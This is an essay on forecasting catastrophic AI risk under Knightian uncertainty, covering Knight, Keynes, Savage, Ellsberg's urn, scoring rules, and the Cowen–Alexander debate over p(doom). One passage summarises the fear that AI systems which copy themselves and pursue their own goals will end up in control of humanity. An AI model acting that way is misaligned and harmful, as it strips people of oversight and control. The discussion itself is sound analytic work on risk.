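# Forecasting Catastrophic Risk from Advanced AI under Knightian Uncertainty

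## Risk, uncertainty and what a probability of catastrophe means

Forecasts of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of the probability that advanced AI systems will kill a large part or all of humanity, or permanently ruin its prospects. "Advanced" here means roughly that the systems match or outdo people at most intellectual work. AI researchers, professional forecasters, economists and philosophers have published estimates ranging from a small fraction of one percent to more than 50 percent. People often call their estimate a "p(doom)", though they do not all mean the same thing by it.

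People disagree both about how probable an AI catastrophe is and about whether it can be given a meaningful probability at all. No AI system has caused such a catastrophe, and no accepted theory predicts when one would. Some people conclude that stating a probability is no more informative than saying "I don't know". Others reply that anyone who makes plans about AI already relies on such a probability, even if they never state it. Economists and statisticians had much the same argument in the twentieth century about business ventures, wars and coloured balls in urns, and people debating AI risk still use their terms.

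### Knight and Keynes

The American economist Frank Knight wanted to explain profit. In the textbook model of perfect competition, rivals bid prices down until they equal costs, leaving no profit for the owner. Yet firms do make profits, and a common explanation was that owners earn them by bearing risk. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, objected that a risk of known size is just another cost. A champagne maker cannot predict which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what share will, so he adds the loss to the price. A building owner likewise turns the risk of fire into a known cost by buying insurance.

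Knight distinguished probabilities by how people arrive at them. The chance of rolling a six on a perfect die can be calculated without throwing it. The chance that a house burns down comes from counting past fires among similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can use neither method, because his situation is too unlike any other, so he has only what Knight called an estimate. Knight proposed calling the measurable cases "risk" and the rest "uncertainty", and he traced profit to uncertainty because no one can insure against it.

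Knight also made some points that favour AI forecasters, though people who cite him against AI forecasts usually leave them out. He observed that business people do attach a probability to their opinions, and that their confidence in an opinion affects what they do as much as the opinion itself. He called it "fatally misleading" to treat that probability as an objective fact about the world. He also thought the boundary between risk and uncertainty was a matter of degree. Nothing is wholly unique, so a loose enough standard of similarity will always produce a reference class, a set of past cases to compare with the new one. For example, one could count how many past factory extensions had succeeded, though Knight doubted that anyone would stake money on the result.

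Knight argued that measuring risks helps because it lets people pool cases. An insurer with ten thousand houses hardly cares which of them burn. But he conceded that for someone facing one isolated case, whether the odds can be measured makes no difference to how they act. He thought sensible people rarely regard a case as isolated, except when a decision stakes a whole fortune or a life. A decision that risks human extinction stakes everyone's life at once. If Knight was right, even a perfectly measured chance of extinction could not be pooled as the champagne maker's risks were.

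*The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937) defends John Maynard Keynes's theory of employment against critics and explains why investment swings so violently and why anyone holds money that earns no interest. Keynes argued that people know very little about the distant future and are intermittently aware of this. He ranked examples by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. The most uncertain were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about these matters and that there was no scientific basis for giving them any calculable probability.

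Keynes also argued, in a step that gets less attention, that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had multiplied each prospect by its probability and added up the results. In practice, they assume that the future will resemble the present, trust that current prices already reflect what lies ahead, and copy one another. Opinions formed this way are prone to sudden collapse. Keynes denied that a calculation was available, but he did not claim that people could do without a substitute for it.

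### Probability as a degree of belief

Around the same time, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy challenged the premise that a probability has to be measured in the world. In work published in 1931, each proposed that a probability is a person's degree of belief, which their choices reveal. The American statistician Leonard Savage developed the idea into a full theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

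A person's choices between bets can show what probability she assigns to an event. Suppose that in February 1937 someone wonders whether the European war in Keynes's example will break out before 1940. She can choose between two tickets. One pays 100 dollars if war breaks out by then. The other pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red, and she is told how many of the balls are red. If none are red, she prefers the war ticket, and if all 100 are red, she prefers the urn ticket. At some number in between, she doesn't care which ticket she gets. If that number is 40, her subjective probability of war is 40%. The procedure works for any event she can understand, with or without past frequencies, which is why the tradition recognises no separate category of events that lack probabilities.

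Savage asked what a person's preferences must look like for this to succeed across the board. He listed seven postulates and proved that anyone who satisfies them behaves as if she had exactly one probability for every event and chose whatever had the highest expected utility, which is the value to her of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and summed. He meant the postulates as standards that a reasonable person would want to meet on reflection, and did not claim that people always meet them. (There is also a well-known argument that people whose probabilities break the rules will accept bets that lose money whatever happens; it belongs with the rationalist case for stating probabilities.)

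Savage's theorem concerns only consistency. Two people can satisfy all seven postulates while one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% and the other at 50%. The theorem gives no way to determine who is closer to the truth, and no reason for a third person to adopt either figure. The procedure with tickets would also not work in practice for extinction, since nobody would be left to collect. We would have to infer a person's belief from other choices, such as how much she would give up now to make the event less likely.

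### Ellsberg's urn

Under one of Savage's postulates, now called the sure-thing principle, if two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, that amount should not affect which bet a person prefers. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, found a case in which many careful people reject this principle, even though it seems obvious.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, an unknown number from 0 to 60 are black, and the rest are yellow. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays 100 dollars.

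| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | wins | loses | loses | exactly 1/3 |
| Black | loses | wins | loses | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | wins | loses | wins | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | loses | wins | wins | exactly 2/3 |

Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No probabilities are consistent with both choices. The first implies that p(red) > p(black). The second implies that p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow), and subtracting p(yellow) from both sides gives p(black) > p(red). Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain the choices either, because every bet has the same two prizes and only the chance of winning can matter. People are picking the bets whose odds they know, as the last column of the table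 shows.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, called such situations ambiguous and described the people choosing in them as deliberate and orderly. He wrote that they act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, though they do not expect it. He had put such urn problems to leading economists and statisticians. Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's rules, but others, including Savage himself by Ellsberg's account, broke them and stood by their choices after thinking it over. A minority consistently preferred the unknown odds, which Ellsberg thought just as reasonable. Laboratory experiments in the 1960s and 1970s repeatedly found the more common preference for known odds.

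The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued that the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn problem are a mistake, though he felt drawn to them himself. People usually prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Raiffa imagined a fair coin toss deciding which bet a person gets. Under plan A, heads gives her red and tails gives her "black or yellow". Under plan B, heads gives her black and tails gives her "red or yellow". Someone who makes the usual choices prefers plan A's bet whichever way the coin lands, so she ought to prefer plan A. But if the ball is red, plan A wins only on heads and plan B only on tails. If it is black, plan A wins only on tails and plan B only on heads. If it is yellow, both win only on tails. Each plan therefore has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so she has no reason to prefer either. Ellsberg answered that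 the coin had changed the problem. That seems fair, because the coin removes the ignorance people were reacting to, but he still has to explain why someone who would prefer plan A's bet after either result should not prefer plan A before the toss.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) later argued in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists consider absurd, such as letting irrelevant past costs sway a decision, or avoiding information. The urn shows why someone might avoid information. Suppose a cautious bettor has picked "black or yellow", and someone offers to tell her, before the bet closes, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both of the two-colour bets win. If it is not, only red and black remain, and her caution leads her to favour red and switch to "red or yellow". Either way, she gets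 the same result as if she had chosen "red or yellow" from the start. She had ranked that bet lower, so by her own ranking she should turn down the free information.

Ellsberg's choosers can be defended on the grounds that satisfying Savage's axioms would require them to behave as if they had a definite probability for black, when nothing they know supports one value over another. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argued that it can be more rational to admit to having too little information for a probability than to pretend otherwise. They held that rationality involves a compromise between coherence and justification. Savage's critics and defenders disagree largely because they weigh these two differently, as do the two sides in much of the dispute over AI. Someone's p(doom) of 7% can be coherent with everything else they believe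 even if they have little justification for choosing it over 2% or 20%.

A defender of single numbers can reply, as Scott Alexander does in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, that a probability isn't meant to measure how much evidence lies behind it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, and so does a coin that you know is biased if you have no idea which way. The figure describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much thought went into it can ask. This reply has some merit, and the difference in evidence does matter once new evidence arrives. Ten heads in a row leave the chance of heads at 50% for a coin known to be fair, but raise it to 11/12, or about 92%, for someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Ellsberg's subjects, however, wanted the difference to count before any new evidence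 came in.

### Ranges, and outcomes nobody has listed

Those who side with Ellsberg's subjects can represent such a person's beliefs with an imprecise probability, which is a set or range of probabilities instead of a single number. In Ellsberg's urn, red has probability 1/3 and black has a range from 0 to 2/3. Ellsberg suggested in his doctoral thesis that people state a lower and an upper figure, which converge as confidence grows and coincide when the evidence settles the matter. Such a range describes one person's beliefs. If experts in a survey give answers between 0.1% and 50%, their answers are a collection of precise probabilities, and each expert may be quite sure of their own.

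Giving a range of probabilities instead of a single number raises problems of its own. In Ellsberg's urn, the known count of balls fixes the ends of the range. Nobody has anything comparable for AI, so "between 1% and 30%" may need as much defending as "10%". A person who starts with the whole range from 0 to 1 can also find it impossible to narrow, because some of the probabilities in it will be extreme enough to stay near 0 or 1 whatever the evidence. The later discussion of decision rules returns to how to choose between actions when the probabilities are ranges.

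A bet on red is a case of risk, since the outcomes and their probabilities are both known. A bet on black is a case of Knightian uncertainty because only the outcomes are known. There would be a deeper kind of ignorance, called radical uncertainty, if the urn might also contain things no one has thought of, so that the list "red, black, yellow" was incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) takes the term from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Knight also briefly mentioned events so revolutionary and unexpected that people could hardly be blamed for failing to foresee them.

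Carpenter and colleagues place AI at this third depth. When regulators assess a new drug, they may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how serious it is and where to look for it. With the most capable AI systems, they argue, analysts cannot list all the harms that would need probabilities. They sort harmful events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that no one has, and they want institutions that keep moving events out of the last group. Their model is a United States terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium through central Atlanta, where no such attack had ever happened. Once someone has described a scenario in that much detail, underwriters can at least start to argue about its likelihood and cost.

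An incomplete list of routes to catastrophe probably does not rule out giving catastrophe a probability, since the outcome can be defined even if some of the routes cannot. Either more than a tenth of humanity dies within some five-year period or it does not. Radical uncertainty does undermine the usual way of building the estimate, which is to list the routes and add up their probabilities. Suppose an analyst finds two separate routes and gives them probabilities of 1% and 0.5%. Her total of 1.5% is at best a lower bound, and it may be too high if she has overlooked a defence that would block one of the routes. She has to rely on judgment to decide how much to add for routes she has not thought of.

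### Which catastrophe?

Even people who are willing to give a single probability of catastrophe often mean different events by it. California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models sets a low threshold for "catastrophic risk", at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than one billion dollars in damage. Forecasters often use "global catastrophe" to mean that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. Extinction means that no humans survive. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

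Extinction is also a global catastrophe, and any global catastrophe passes the 50-death threshold, so a consistent person's probabilities must fall or stay level as the threshold rises. Existential catastrophe does not fit neatly into this order. A permanent worldwide dictatorship run with AI might count as one without killing a tenth of humanity. A pandemic that killed a third of the world might not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

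A hypothetical forecaster could consistently give 60% to an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths, 4% to a global catastrophe, 3% to an existential one and 1% to extinction. A reader who saw only the 60% might think her an alarmist, while one who saw only the 1% might think her fairly relaxed. People with different beliefs can also give the same figure. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as putting the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe at 20%. Elsewhere, Alexander gives 20% as his own figure for AI destroying all humans before 2100. Anyone who gives 20% to the death of everyone must give at least 20% to a global catastrophe over the same period, and presumably more, so matching figures here would hide a disagreement.

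The period a forecast covers matters about as much as the threshold. A constant chance of 0.2% a year comes to 1% over five years and about 14% over seventy-five. Conditions matter too. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe if AI surpasses people at most work, an even chance of that happening, and no danger otherwise would put the overall chance at 5%. No general formula converts a figure for one threshold into a figure for another, because the conversion depends on beliefs about how disasters grow, and forecasters often disagree about that.

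### Grading a forecast

Knight described one way that might give judgments about unique events some objective basis. He wrote that people can collect a person's past judgments on all sorts of matters and see how often that person was right, instead of collecting events similar to the one at hand. He thought this worked only within narrow limits, and modern forecasting is largely an attempt to find out how wide those limits are.

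The basic test of probability forecasts is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the events given a 20% probability should happen. Calibration alone is a weak test. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Scoring rules therefore compare each forecast with its outcome, so forecasters also score better if they can tell rainy days from dry ones.

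The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.2² = 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does. The logarithmic score, in the version where lower is also better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what occurred. The same 20% forecast scores −ln 0.8, about 0.22, if the event does not happen, and −ln 0.2, about 1.61, if it does. Under both rules, forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. With the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the chance is q and announces p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

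The Brier and logarithmic rules differ on rare events, and AI catastrophe is a rare event on most estimates. If one forecaster says 0.1%, another says 5%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.998 and 0.903, so the first does only slightly worse. Their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 3.0. The logarithmic rule penalizes misplaced near-certainty heavily, and the penalty grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero.

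If the event does not happen, both rules give the lower forecast a better score, but the difference is tiny (0.000001 against 0.0025 on the Brier score). Telling small probabilities apart takes a great many questions. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of a hundred independent events, another gives 0.1% to each, and none of the events occurs. That result had a 37% chance if the first forecaster was right and a 90% chance if the second was, so it favours the second by a factor of only about two and a half. Human extinction is a single question, and the only answer anyone could record is that it has not happened yet.

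## Tyler Cowen's case for agnosticism

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, holds that nobody can forecast where advanced AI will lead in the long run, and that society should go ahead with it. He set out both views in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The essay is best known for its claim about forecasting, but its advice depends more on the claim that the world cannot stay as it is in any case.

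### The argument of March 2023

Cowen starts from two things that nearly all living Americans have been able to take for granted. Their country has dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and no truly radical new technology has upset their lives. He expects AI to be such a technology, and thinks events in Ukraine or Taiwan could end American dominance.

He then turns to earlier technologies. Nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea of what would follow. The press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, and Cowen also connects it with the wars of religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. People at the start of the fossil fuel era knew just as little about what was coming, and presumably so did the people who first tamed fire. Cowen thinks it was still right to go ahead with fire and printing. He thinks people can predict the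 short-run effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but that no one is any good at predicting its long-run effects, including Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects AI to kill everyone.

If that is right, every detailed story about the long-run future of AI is improbable, including the one in which AI wipes out humanity. Cowen calls the proper attitude "radical agnosticism". He doesn't try to rebut the pessimists point by point, because he thinks people who reason about the future from scratch get gloomier the longer they go on, whatever the truth is. Destroying is easier than creating, so it is also easier to describe how everything ends than how a changed world would work. Someone in 1800 who learned that the population would one day reach eight billion could easily have predicted famine, but could hardly have described synthetic fertiliser.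 Cowen appeals to Friedrich Hayek, who stressed how much knowledge is scattered among millions of people, where no planner can collect it, and to Karl Popper, who argued that the course of history depends on discoveries that nobody can predict before making them.

Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. The calm of recent decades is ending with or without AI, so people will face radical uncertainty whatever they do, and they may as well get something in return. He thinks cheaper intelligence would bring immense benefits, help against other existential risks and prolong America's lead a little. Waiting might mean that China shapes the technology instead, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation when governments could not even revive the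 World Trade Organization. He also doubts that a civilisation that turned away from more intelligence would survive for long. He concludes that "we should take the plunge". He does support work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

Cowen claims that no long-range forecast about AI is reliable and that we should go ahead with developing AI. The second claim doesn't follow from the first without a further premise. Someone who accepted everything he says about the printing press could just as consistently want to halt AI, since people often turn down gambles whose odds they can't assess, as most of Ellsberg's subjects did.

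### How much can anyone foresee?

Cowen's argument from history is persuasive about details. In *Thinking about Life with AI*, published in Daily Nous, the philosopher Justin Weinberg looked back at a 1950 Popular Mechanics article about life in the year 2000. He credited it with anticipating, in some form, video calls and the spread of plastics, but it assumed that a housewife would do the cleaning. He concluded that social changes are harder to predict than some technological ones. That may be too generous to the technological predictions, since one of his readers pointed out that the article also had the housewife hosing down waterproof furniture and melting plastic dishes in hot water.

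Weinberg also noticed that Cowen makes a bold prediction himself when he says that AI will overturn most people's lives and be as unpredictable in its effects as fire. This shows that Cowen thinks some broad forecasts are possible, but it doesn't refute his agnosticism, since someone can know that a large change is coming without knowing its details.

People in the past had a chance of getting broad forecasts right. Someone who watched humans tame fire couldn't have foreseen the steam engine, but could reasonably have guessed that humans would gain power over nature and that many other animals would be worse off as a result. Early in the Industrial Revolution, someone could reasonably have expected industrial countries to dominate the rest. Many people who fear AI rely on this kind of broad forecast. They expect that systems that think better and faster than people, can copy themselves, and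 pursue their own goals will end up in control, and that humans will probably fare badly. They may be wrong, but their claim doesn't depend on predicting a particular sequence of events.

Cowen moves too quickly from saying that every specific scenario is unlikely to calling extinction a distant possibility. Many scenarios might share the same outcome, whether extinction or survival. Suppose there are a hundred detailed futures with AI, each with a probability of 1%. If everyone dies in two of them, the chance of extinction is 2%, and if everyone dies in forty, it is 40%. A forecaster who believes either figure can agree with Cowen that each scenario is very unlikely.

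Cowen's point about drifting into pessimism is better, because it gives a reason to discount elaborate stories of doom without refuting each of them, though it is hard to say how large the discount should be. His premise that destruction is easier than creation also partly weakens his case, because if it is true, people should expect more destruction as well as more talk about it.

A defender of Cowen can find support in the philosopher David Hume, who held that people learn what causes what from experience, not from reasoning alone. Nobody has experience of an AI system that surpasses humanity, so on Hume's view an argument about what one would do is closer to a guess than a deduction. Hume was also a historian, and his history of England shows events depending on many circumstances. An argument that considers only the technology will leave out much of what decides the outcome, so Cowen's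 point about China is relevant.

Long arguments are also fragile. Cowen makes fun of a "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". If a conclusion needs all nine parts, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 39% chance of holding. If each part is 80% likely, the chance falls to 13%.

Those figures should trouble anyone who is nearly certain of doom, but neither is small enough to ignore. Hume's doubts should also make people less sure that the danger is slight, which can raise a very low estimate. Suppose someone puts the risk at 0.5% but admits a one-in-ten chance that new evidence will rightly persuade her it is 10%. Her estimate today should be at least 1%, because that possibility alone contributes a tenth of 10%.

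An empiricist also has to consider new events. In September 2026, Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that a run of hacks had made AI safety problems real, though he left open whether to blame uncontrollable technology or careless companies. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had cited the most prominent case, a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, when he called for slower progress. Although a follower of Hume could fairly say that getting from a hack to extinction still takes speculation, it is harder than it was in 2023 to say that the worry rests only on armchair reasoning.

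### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander objected to how Cowen gets from ignorance to advice. According to Alexander, Cowen argues that because nobody has any idea how AI will go, it will be fine. Alexander called this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy and said the conclusion doesn't follow. He wasn't claiming that AI would probably end badly, since he put the chance of extinction at 33%. He said he had trouble finding a strong version of the argument, and he tried three versions.

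Cowen may be starting from a very low base rate. Hardly anything threatens to kill all of humanity, so it should take strong evidence to believe that AI will, and there is no strong evidence when everything is uncertain. Alexander asks the reader to imagine an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. No one would know what was going to happen, but it would be strange to conclude that the ship was harmless. There is no base rate for alien starships, and Alexander thinks there is none for machines more intelligent than humans either, because people can get almost any answer by choosing which past events to count.

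Another possibility is that Cowen is counting scenarios. If extinction is one of a hundred ways AI could turn out, its chance might seem to be 1%. Alexander tries the same reasoning on the starship. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium, make converts or settle on Venus, or they might have died long ago and left the ship drifting. They might also kill everyone. He could bring his estimate of the risk below half a percent by thinking up enough harmless scenarios, without learning anything about the ship. The method assumes that the scenarios are equally likely and equally specific, but "aliens who want to study us" is a much broader category than "aliens whose religion makes them hand out gingerbread cookies every 555 galactic years".

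Or Cowen may think we should treat a risk as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this with doctors early in the COVID-19 pandemic who told the public to relax because no research showed that the virus could spread between people, even though none showed that it couldn't.

The scenario-counting version comes closest to what Cowen wrote, which is that every future is distant and extinction is just one more of them. Alexander's objection to this version succeeds, for the reason illustrated by the hundred imaginary futures. He is also right to press Cowen on the word "distant", which could mean 1% or 33%. Keynes said that nobody knew the price of copper twenty years ahead, but he did not conclude that a high price was unlikely. If Cowen has no idea how AI will turn out, he has no grounds for calling extinction improbable.

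Alexander's argument is weaker when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. His example is whether "bloxors are greeblic", which is nonsense, so there is no reason to favour either answer. With AI, the probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Treating extinction and survival as equally likely gives extinction 50%. If survival is split into a future that humans control and one that AI controls, treating the three outcomes as equally likely gives extinction 33%. Alexander had just objected to Cowen's scenarios for much the same reason. Cowen could answer that total uncertainty supports only the whole range from 0% to 100%, not any single number. That would be more consistent, but the range includes 90% as well as 0.1%, so it wouldn't justify the word "distant".

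### No option of standing still

Alexander quotes much of Cowen's essay but not the passage about the plane. In that passage, Cowen says that people don't know what will happen if they build AI or if they don't, so their ignorance can't count against building it. They have to choose by what they can foresee, which for Cowen means the nearer benefits. This is a respectable way to make a decision. Someone choosing between two jobs has no idea how either will affect her great-grandchildren, so she sensibly goes by the pay and the commute. The charge of a Safe Uncertainty Fallacy doesn't apply to this argument, because Cowen doesn't infer safety from ignorance.

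However, the argument shows only that waiting carries some risk, not that it carries as much risk as going ahead. People who must fly sooner or later can still choose a different plane or give the mechanics another week. The choice about AI is mostly between building it faster and building it more slowly, with more or less checking, and none of those options requires stopping change altogether. The starship example doesn't fit this choice, because humanity isn't building the starship and can't delay its arrival.

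Cowen's reasons for going ahead with AI are also forecasts. He predicts that AI will bring immense benefits and extend America's lead, and that rivals will carry on if America stops. If he can rely on these forecasts, others can rely on forecasts about how AI systems will behave. If nobody can rely on any of them, he has no reason to prefer building AI to waiting. He could answer that his forecasts are short-run, and that he thinks people can make short-run forecasts. But he also wrote in 2023 that the upheaval would probably come soon, and if powerful AI arrives within a few years, some of its dangers are short-run too.

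Cowen's advice to take the plunge matters only if society has a choice. When The Free Press reprinted the essay as Cowen (2023), an editor introduced it as an argument that AI "cannot and will not be stopped", which would leave nothing to decide. But even if advanced AI is inevitable, society may still be able to choose how fast it arrives. Alexander joked that America had in fact designed its society for strangling innovation, and that AI was the one problem such a society was equipped to solve. He was exaggerating, but a country that can delay housing and power stations for years can presumably delay a data centre. The belief that no one can slow AI down may also be partly self-fulfilling, because a government that holds it won't seek an agreement to do so.

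Cowen's premise that no international cooperation was available has looked weaker since late September 2026, when the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. A dialogue is still well short of an agreement to slow down. Earlier that month, as Alberto recounts, President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold China back.

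Cowen may still be right that America should go ahead. Suppose that racing to build AI carries a 10% chance of extinction and letting China build it first carries a 15% chance. Someone who believed those figures and saw no third option would go ahead, but would hardly call extinction a distant possibility. The argument from rivalry with China compares two risks, so it doesn't need agnosticism. If anything, agnosticism weakens the argument, because someone with no idea of either risk can't say which is lower.

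### What Cowen has kept and changed

Cowen gave a more direct reason for going ahead in a November 2023 Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives. He said that AI was more likely to lower total existential risk than to raise it, because better science would help against other dangers. He admitted that nobody has a scientific way to measure the net effect. If he is right, going ahead is safer, and his claim that we should do so has the support it lacked in March, although he has to give up some of his agnosticism to make this argument.

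Suppose that without AI there is a 10% chance of existential catastrophe this century, and that AI would halve that risk. The chance of surviving the non-AI dangers then rises from 90% to 95%. AI lowers the total risk only if the danger it adds is below about 5.3%, because 0.95 × (1 − 0.053) is roughly 0.90. If the other dangers come to only 2% without AI, the danger AI adds must stay below about 1%. So unless Cowen thinks the other dangers are very large, his claim implies that his p(doom) is at most a few percent.

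The same assumptions can be used to estimate the effect of delaying AI. A 10% risk over a century is about 0.1% a year. If AI would halve that, each year of delay adds about 0.05 percentage points of risk, and a five-year delay adds about a quarter of a point. Counting existential risk alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the danger from AI itself by more than that, for example from 3% to 2.7%. This leaves out the other benefits of having AI sooner and the chance that a rival overtakes during the delay, and Cowen gives weight to both. He could also reject the numbers, but if his reason is that such things are unknowable, he can't also say that AI probably lowers the total risk.

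In the column, Cowen would rather avoid the question "What is your p(doom)?" He prefers to ask what to do given that "we're not going to stop AI", and answers that people should work to make it safer. That is sensible, and most of the pessimists he criticises would agree. But it leaves open how much to spend on safety and how long to test a system before releasing it, which depend partly on how likely a disaster is. He also complained that little peer-reviewed research supported the pessimists, and that market prices showed no sign of impending doom.

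In 2026 Cowen still opposed slowing AI down. The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen*, a list of his columns, includes "How to Lose the AI Arms Race" from March, with a subheading that says America's enemies won't put the brakes on. That summer he wrote in The Free Press that when a friend asked what could stop AI or slow it significantly, he answered, "Not much." After Amodei called for slower progress in September, Cowen wrote that the proposal would amount to a brief, apparent pause before a new acceleration, according to Domani's *Dietro gli allarmi apocalittici di Amodei, Altman & co c'è la sfida*. The Italian newspaper also reported that Cowen sits on Anthropic's council of economic advisers.

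He has also kept challenging people who expect disaster to bet on it in the markets. The podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, lists a post in which Cowen says they should buy puts, options that gain value when prices fall. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the tips he had received from people worried about AI safety were mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia.

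The clearest change is that Cowen is now willing to predict more. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he told a New York audience that "AI will not bring mass unemployment", although it would change most jobs. According to a description of one of his talks in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), human bottlenecks will limit AI's effect on economic growth to an increase from about 2% a year to about 2.5%. After fifty years, that extra half a percentage point would make an economy about 28% larger than it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain but not an obvious break in history.

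These forecasts don't strictly contradict Cowen's 2023 essay, which allowed for short-run prediction, and he may intend them for only the next decade or two. But human bottlenecks can limit growth only if humans are still alive and doing much of the work. Anyone who confidently predicts 2.5% growth on those grounds therefore assigns a low probability, over the forecast period, to the futures that Yudkowsky fears.

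## The rationalist case for stating a probability

Cowen calls extinction a distant possibility but won't say how distant. The rationalists think he should give a probability. They are a loose community that grew up around LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, and they try to form and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Scott Alexander, one of their best-known writers, defended giving probabilities to one-off events in a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He was answering people who accept that a ball from an urn can have a 40% chance of being white, but who think a 45% chance of a Mars landing before 2050 is a made-up number.

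### What a number adds

Alexander first argues that numbers are clearer than words. If the head of a team of space experts reported that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050, few would object, even though there are no past Mars programmes to count. But "very unlikely" also describes reaching Pluto by then, or the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. To distinguish these in words, the expert would need more and more phrases, and her listeners would have to guess what each one meant. Saying "about 5%" is easier. A space agency might plan quite differently for 5% and for 25%, though either could be called "unlikely".

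Critics complain that giving a number implies more knowledge than the speaker has. Alexander replies that a probability isn't meant to measure the evidence behind it. The same is true of ordinary words. He would answer "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism, and also if asked whether drinking monkey blood does, though dozens of good studies support the first answer and nobody has ever had a reason to study the second question.

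Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who host the podcast Increments, reply to the essay point by point in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*. They call it "insane" that 50% should mean both "equally likely" and "I have no idea", and think this makes communication worse. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, offers a way to distinguish the two. In its example, a die has a star on one side, no star on two others, and three sides that nobody has seen. The brief calls the support for rolling a star "belief", which is 1/6 because one side is known to have a star. The "plausibility" of a star is 4/6 because the three unseen sides might have stars too. The gap between the two figures comes from ignorance and shrinks as people look at the hidden sides. Someone who must give one number might guess that half of the hidden sides have stars and say 42%.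 That is easier to use than "1/6 to 4/6", but it gives the listener less information, and she may not think to ask for the rest.

Alexander's best argument is about forecasters with a track record. Samotsvety is a team of forecasters who win contests and sell their forecasts to clients. If they put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%, nobody can rerun the presidency to check, but 17% still has properties that 38% lacks. About 17% of all the events to which they give that probability happen. Other good forecasters would independently reach a similar number, and Samotsvety revises its own sensibly as news comes in. An oil company that relied on Samotsvety's numbers would do better over the years than one that picked numbers at random. Alexander thinks people may as well call such a number the chance of the event, and he suggests the word "shmrobability" for anyone who objects on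 metaphysical grounds.

This argument shows that a probability can be useful even if the event never repeats, as long as the forecaster makes many forecasts. It gives much less support to numbers about AI. Alexander concedes that people should hold those more lightly than numbers about Mars or impeachment, but he thinks even a weakly held opinion is best stated as a number. Everyone knows that most technologies have not destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. People who weigh such facts form some view of the risk, and they can state it clearly as a percentage. That seems right, but a clearly stated opinion is much less informative than a 17% from Samotsvety, because no company can test its p(doom) over a hundred arrivals of advanced AI.

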